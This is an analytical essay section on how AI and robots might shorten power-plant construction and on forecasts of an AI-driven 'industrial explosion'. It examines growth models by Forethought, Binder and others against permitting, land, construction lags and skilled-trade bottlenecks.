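The permit figures assume that the developer spends six of the 18 months writing the application and answering questions, and that officials spend four months analysing it. The low estimate applies the 15% saving from environmental reviews to the developer's six months. The high estimate applies the 50% saving from the Idaho trial to the same six months, and adds a month saved by officials who also use AI. Both estimates are generous because they treat a reduction in effort as an equal reduction in calendar time.

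The other ranges are judgements based on less evidence. The need to negotiate limits the saving on sites and customers. The two months for foundations assume that driverless excavators work at night and that crews are better coordinated. The savings on installation and commissioning would come from less waiting and faster fault-finding. The estimate does not account for opponents using AI to write longer objections, which could cancel part of the gain.

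A plant that needs a grid connection might save up to five and a half months more if studies were delaying it and the grid operator automated its simulations. Automating them would save no time if the plant were waiting for a transformer.

The upper figures are possible only if the developer, officials and contractors all use AI. A developer that automated only its own work would save about one to three months with the slow turbine and about two to six months with the fast one.

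## Forecasts of fast physical growth after automation

AI can shorten a gas plant's schedule by a few months while people still do most of the physical work. Some researchers expect a much larger change once robots can do that work too. Robots could then build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power plants they need, and production would no longer depend on the number of trained workers. These researchers call the result an industrial explosion. If they are right, today's shortages of turbines and electricians would last only a few years after the explosion began.

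### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the stages of this growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. (Forethought is a group that studies the effects of advanced AI.) In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching each one through a camera and microphone, advising them as they work and coordinating large crews. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output roughly tenfold. Output would double as ordinary workers came closer to the best ones, triple as firms came to run as well as the top firms do, and double again as office workers whose jobs AI had taken moved into manual work.

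The figure looks far too high for power plants in the short run. If crews on the hypothetical gas plant did all the on-site work twice as fast, the plant would open after 42 months instead of 48, because the turbine would still arrive in month 36. The former office workers would also need years of training before they could legally wire the plant or weld its steam lines.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast their number could double. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so by the first method they could in principle replace that capital in about two years. (Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) Running factories day and night under better management might cut the time to a year. The second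 method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build robot factories raises the estimate to about a year.

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, so there are precedents for a large acceleration. The note mostly gives a doubling time of about a year but in one place gives "a few years", so its estimate is rough.

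### Binder's self-reproducing economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and the longer technical series behind it present the most careful version of the case for fast physical growth. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machine parts. Other tables record what buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

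Binder then supposes that robots and AI do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g, which is the economy's self-reproduction rate.

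Suppose a single industry needs 80 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and producing that dollar uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 50 cents can go into new equipment, so the industry can grow by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63% a year. Binder's results for the whole economy are similar.

| Assumption, starting from 2017 American methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
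|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories keep their present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Factories also run at an emergency pace | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to these rates because robots would be cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present factory hours would rise from 1.2 years to just over two years.

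Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy could reinvest only half its output and still double every 20 months.

The United States would need several years to reach that pace because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder modelled the change industry by industry while holding people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, while electricity takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. In a slower case, where the economy saves 30% of its output and construction lags average a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

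Energy limits growth more than any other sector. In Binder's calculations, a power industry built on today's solar panels needs 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while machine-tool makers need about a month. In a version of the model that leaves out offices and other things only human workers need, switching from fossil fuels to solar would lengthen the economy's shortest doubling time from about 7 months to 17.

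Binder thinks better designs could relieve this. Most of a solar panel's material is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, a thin panel that lasted one year would be a better use of energy. He estimates that such a system, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Allowing for factories and transport, the energy system could double in ten days to a month. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this the only public estimate its researchers know of for how quickly an AI workforce could build a specific technology. The design depends on perovskite solar cells that nobody yet makes at that scale, so it is of little use for judging what a company could order now.

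Binder's data also cast doubt on the threefold gain that Forethought expects from better management. An American factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap, which would raise output by only about 15%. The two estimates may use different measures of productivity, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

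### Permits, land and refusal in the models

Forethought mentions regulation as one of several human factors that could slow AI-directed work, and adds that people may choose not to automate everything. It doesn't estimate the effect of either. It treats the whole planet as the limit on space, with robots eventually using 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Binder has thought more about regulation, but his calculations largely leave it out. In the part of the series that gives each industry its own construction time, the fast scenario excludes all regulatory time and order backlogs. For a power transformer, Binder counts the roughly three months it takes to make one, not the two and a half years a buyer may now wait. This makes sense if transformer factories are also multiplying, but less so in the first few years, when buyers would still be competing for the output of existing factories.

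*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, says in its introduction that the roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is partly fair, because the 2017 data come from a regulated economy and so include the cost of equipment such as pollution controls. The data also include the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates, but a fast-growing economy would lose much more by waiting.

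The model's transition also groups the economy into 71 industries, which can hide a shortage within one of them. For example, turbine blades come from a handful of foundries, but the model counts those foundries as part of a much larger metals industry. Binder has accepted that the grouping could also hide a chip shortage.

The capital tables cover buildings and equipment but not land. The United States physically has enough land. American power plants deliver about 500 GW on average, and doubling that with solar would take roughly 2,000 GW of panels. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 12 million acres, or about half a per cent of the country. Spread evenly, that would be nearly 4,000 acres in every county, and many counties would refuse to allow it.

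Binder replies that refusals would move the construction elsewhere. A permissive state would collect the profits its neighbour gave up, and a permissive country would soon have a much larger industrial base than one that banned robots. His calculations partly support this. If investors put 13% of national output into the automated sector every year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve, because the sector grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Refusal by most places could therefore delay growth by several years without stopping it. But the few willing places would have to supply the land and energy, and be able to buy machines from everyone else at the beginning. A city that needs a power plant would also gain little from one built in another country.

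### How construction lags slow growth

A one-sector model shows why waiting matters more in a fast economy. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year and the economy reinvests all of them. New capital starts working L years after the economy commits the resources to build it. The amount entering service today therefore depends on how much capital the economy had L years ago. If capital grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−gL), which gives

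g = a × exp(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides, so a computer finds it by trial and error. With a = 0.8, the results are:

| Lag L | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 years | about 3,000-fold |
| 0.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years | about 380-fold |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | about 43-fold |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | about 11-fold |

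Even with a five-year lag, growth is far faster than any in economic history, which is why Binder says lags can't prevent a growth explosion. But lags greatly reduce how much the economy has built after a decade.

The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders spend money throughout construction. If they spend it evenly, the lag is half the construction time, so a six-month lag corresponds to a plant built in a year. Binder hopes robot crews could finish large buildings in three to six months. His example of current best practice is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says took 168 days, though it took about eight months.

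A permit wait affects growth differently because the applicant has spent little by then. Suppose a developer pays a share d of a plant's cost, waits P years for the permit, and then spends the rest with the usual lag L. The equation becomes

g × exp(gL) × (1 − d + d × exp(gP)) = a

Keep a at 0.8 and L at half a year, and add a three-year permit wait.

| Share of the cost paid before the permit wait | Doubling time |
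|---|---|
| No permit wait | 1.17 years |
| 2%, for studies and an option on land | 1.24 years |
| 10%, about the size of an equipment deposit | 1.45 years |
| 100%, with the finished plant standing idle | 2.39 years |

A three-year wait for paperwork barely slows later growth if little money is tied up and developers plan for it. The first plants still open three years late, because nobody applied for them earlier. Developers would also have to apply for more than five times as many new plants as they currently need, because demand for new plants would grow that much in three years at a doubling time of 1.24 years.

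Permitting could therefore limit how many plants are built each year, as well as delay each one. If a country has 100 plants and its officials can approve only 20 more a year, it needs five years to reach 200 plants and another ten to reach 400, however fast robots can build them. Growth would be linear instead of compounding. To avoid this, the permit office would have to automate too, and so would anyone who wanted to read the applications carefully enough to object.

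### Tasks that robots cannot do

Economists who doubt forecasts of explosive growth usually point to the tasks that remain unautomated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In this account, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to American history and find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from workers to faster-improving machines. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarising a talk on the research, says that automation accounts for about half of past growth. Automation can also create bottlenecks and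 spread capital thinly over more tasks.

The model's forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which assumes that everything improves as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly from assuming earlier automation. The disagreement is therefore more about when machines will be able to do the work than about what happens afterwards.

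Binder argues that a few remaining tasks would matter less than people think. Suppose robots can do 19 tasks out of 20. The workers they replace can all move to the last one, so output can rise twentyfold before the economy runs short of people again. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave a more general formula in 2023. If people still do a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the rest almost without limit, output rises by a factor of

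(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Binder's twentyfold gain is the strictest case, in which σ is zero. If a quarter of tasks stay human, output rises fourfold when σ is zero and eightfold when it is one-third. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that bottlenecks as bad as the second case could well prevent explosive growth.

Both calculations assume that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. That could be true of the whole economy after ten years, but power plants need particular trades. If robots took over everything except high-pressure welding and boiler work, millions of former drivers and accountants would not help until they had trained. Apprenticeships take years. AI coaching might shorten the learning, but not the supervised hours that Texas requires for an electrician's licence.

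In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a conclusion close to Binder's by a different argument. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control. He lists energy production and infrastructure maintenance among the likely bottlenecks. He concludes that as computing power grows, automating every bottleneck becomes worthwhile, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

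In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara, who teaches at a Barcelona business school, changes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is that some things people do easily, such as handling objects, are much harder for computers than mathematics. Bara therefore allows for physical tasks that need far more computing than mental ones, or that can't be automated at all. If half of production depends on such tasks, and the number of workers and their productivity stay fixed, 20% growth in computing gives only 10% growth in output.

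In Bara's numerical example, AI automates mental work in about 12 years and physical work in about 92. The second figure seems to rest on a units mistake, because Bara puts the world's AI computing at 10²² operations a second and then uses 10²² as the total for a year. Correcting for the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year brings physical automation forward to about year six. The example also has only half a million workers. With an American workforce of 160 million, the corrected figure is about 35 years. The paper therefore gives little reason to believe any particular date.

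Its formula may also overstate what automation can achieve, because it lets extra computing make up for missing physical work, and more computing can't replace a missing weld. The best evidence on this still comes from building sites, where robots can place solar panels and dig trenches but people make the difficult steam joints.

Human checking could also be a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must verify limits growth, and calls this the ultimate weak link. American law already requires licensed engineers and company officials to do some of this checking at power plants. An economy that doubled its number of power plants every year would also have to double the number of these engineers and officials, or change the law.

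### Regulation and slow adoption

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered whether governments could prevent explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year or more. A government could restrict large training runs, require human supervision or limit the data that AI companies use. They thought such rules were unlikely to hold for decades, because the economic and military rewards of breaking them would be so large. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than to nuclear power, which regulation slowed. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery secret from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and skilled workers.

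These examples suggest that no single country could keep the technology from the rest of the world, but they are weaker evidence of how fast any one country would build. A developer cannot secretly build a power plant in a county that has refused it, so nuclear power seems the better comparison for construction. Erdil and Besiroglu were writing about rules for AI itself and did not examine zoning or air permits.

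The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slow transition even without bans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Organisations and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes can be fatal. Their example is electricity, which did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners reorganised their buildings and work around electric motors.

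Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion. Since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he thinks a few more years hardly matter. He also expects such AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new machine, because it could step into existing jobs. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is already spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have mostly failed to appear. But software needs no building site, so how fast it spreads is weak evidence about how fast construction can go.

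The factory example may even support Binder's argument. Factory owners had to work around old buildings and steam engines, whereas a new robot factory could have the right layout from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the utilities and permit offices that new plants depend on, because these have to keep serving the public while they change.

Another objection is that an economy can't double every year if people don't want twice as many things. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend on whether governments or companies wanted the extra capacity for something else, such as weapons.

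### The robot zones of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028. AI can build a robot economy there without the usual bureaucracy. Converted factories soon make about a million robots a month. In one of the two endings, the robot economy has filled the zones by early 2030.

A zone of this kind would help with some constraints much more than others.

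| Constraint | What a zone could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Permit waits and environmental reviews inside the zone | Manufacturing, construction and testing |
| Rate limit | Little at first | Output of turbines, transformers, robot parts and chips |
| Price | Tax breaks and cheap land | Competition with other buyers for the same machines |
| Refusal | The host government has already agreed | Pipelines, power lines and water from outside the zone |

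A million robots a month is 12 million a year. According to Forethought, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made by May 2025. Materials would not be a problem, because 12 million robots at 70 kilograms each weigh about as much as 560,000 cars, and the world makes more than 100 times that many cars every year. Makers of motors, gears and hands would have much more trouble expanding. An Epoch AI study that Binder cites found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, so the scenario's output is imaginable, but its date is early.

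The robots would also need power. Binder assumes each draws about a kilowatt, so a year's production would need 12 GW when all of them are working. The computers that control them would need roughly another 5 GW on his central estimate. The total, about 17 GW, is more than twice the most data-centre capacity the United States has ever connected in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because robots could plug in at many existing sites, but a zone full of new factories would need its own large supply. If the zone ordered heavy gas turbines when it opened in 2028, they would arrive around 2033 at today's lead times, though solar panels and piston engines would come sooner.

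An American president couldn't create the whole zone alone, because developers usually need state permits even on federal land. A willing state could do more. The closest real example is Southaven, Mississippi, where a state permit exemption helped xAI build very quickly, but the company has had to defend the arrangement in court. China or Abu Dhabi could set up a zone much more easily.

Using a new model published in December 2025, the group that wrote the scenario expected AI to fully automate coding a few years later than its earlier model had forecast. This delays the robots only because the scenario needs very capable AI to design them and run their factories. It doesn't make the factories or their power supply any easier to build.

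### Possible, legal and likely

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Moorhouse, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but say very little about how likely it is. Even the possibility depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, because Binder's calculation combines today's production methods with robots that can replace people at every task. Binder says that current AI is not close to doing all human work and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

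| Forecast | Possible with today's techniques? | Possible under today's American law? | Likely by a given date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed workers raise physical output tenfold | Probably not; some gain is already possible | Yes, apart from licensing and training rules | Forethought gives no date |
| An automated economy doubles every one to two years | Only with much better robots | Not at that pace, since permits and sites would run short | Binder gives no date |
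| American electricity doubles about four years after full automation | Only with much better robots | Only if most states and counties agreed | Depends on when full automation comes |
| Factories make a million robots a month in 2028 | They might make the bodies; the robots couldn't yet do most human work | Mostly yes | Very unlikely |
| Robot zones open in 2028 | Yes, though the robots would be limited | Only in part without new laws | Possible abroad, unlikely in the United States |

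The electricity forecast is the most relevant to power plants. Doubling American supply in four years would require adding an average of 125 GW a year. That is almost twice the likely average output of the wind and solar plants that China added in 2025, and China has a far larger equipment industry and a government that wants those plants. Robots might allow the United States to build that fast, but they would first have to expand its equipment industry, and developers would have to find communities willing to accept the plants.

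If AI could do all human work by 2030 and everything else went as Binder's central case assumes, American electricity supply would double by about 2034. A plant that has to open before then still needs a turbine from an existing factory, a permit from an existing permitting office and workers who are already trained.
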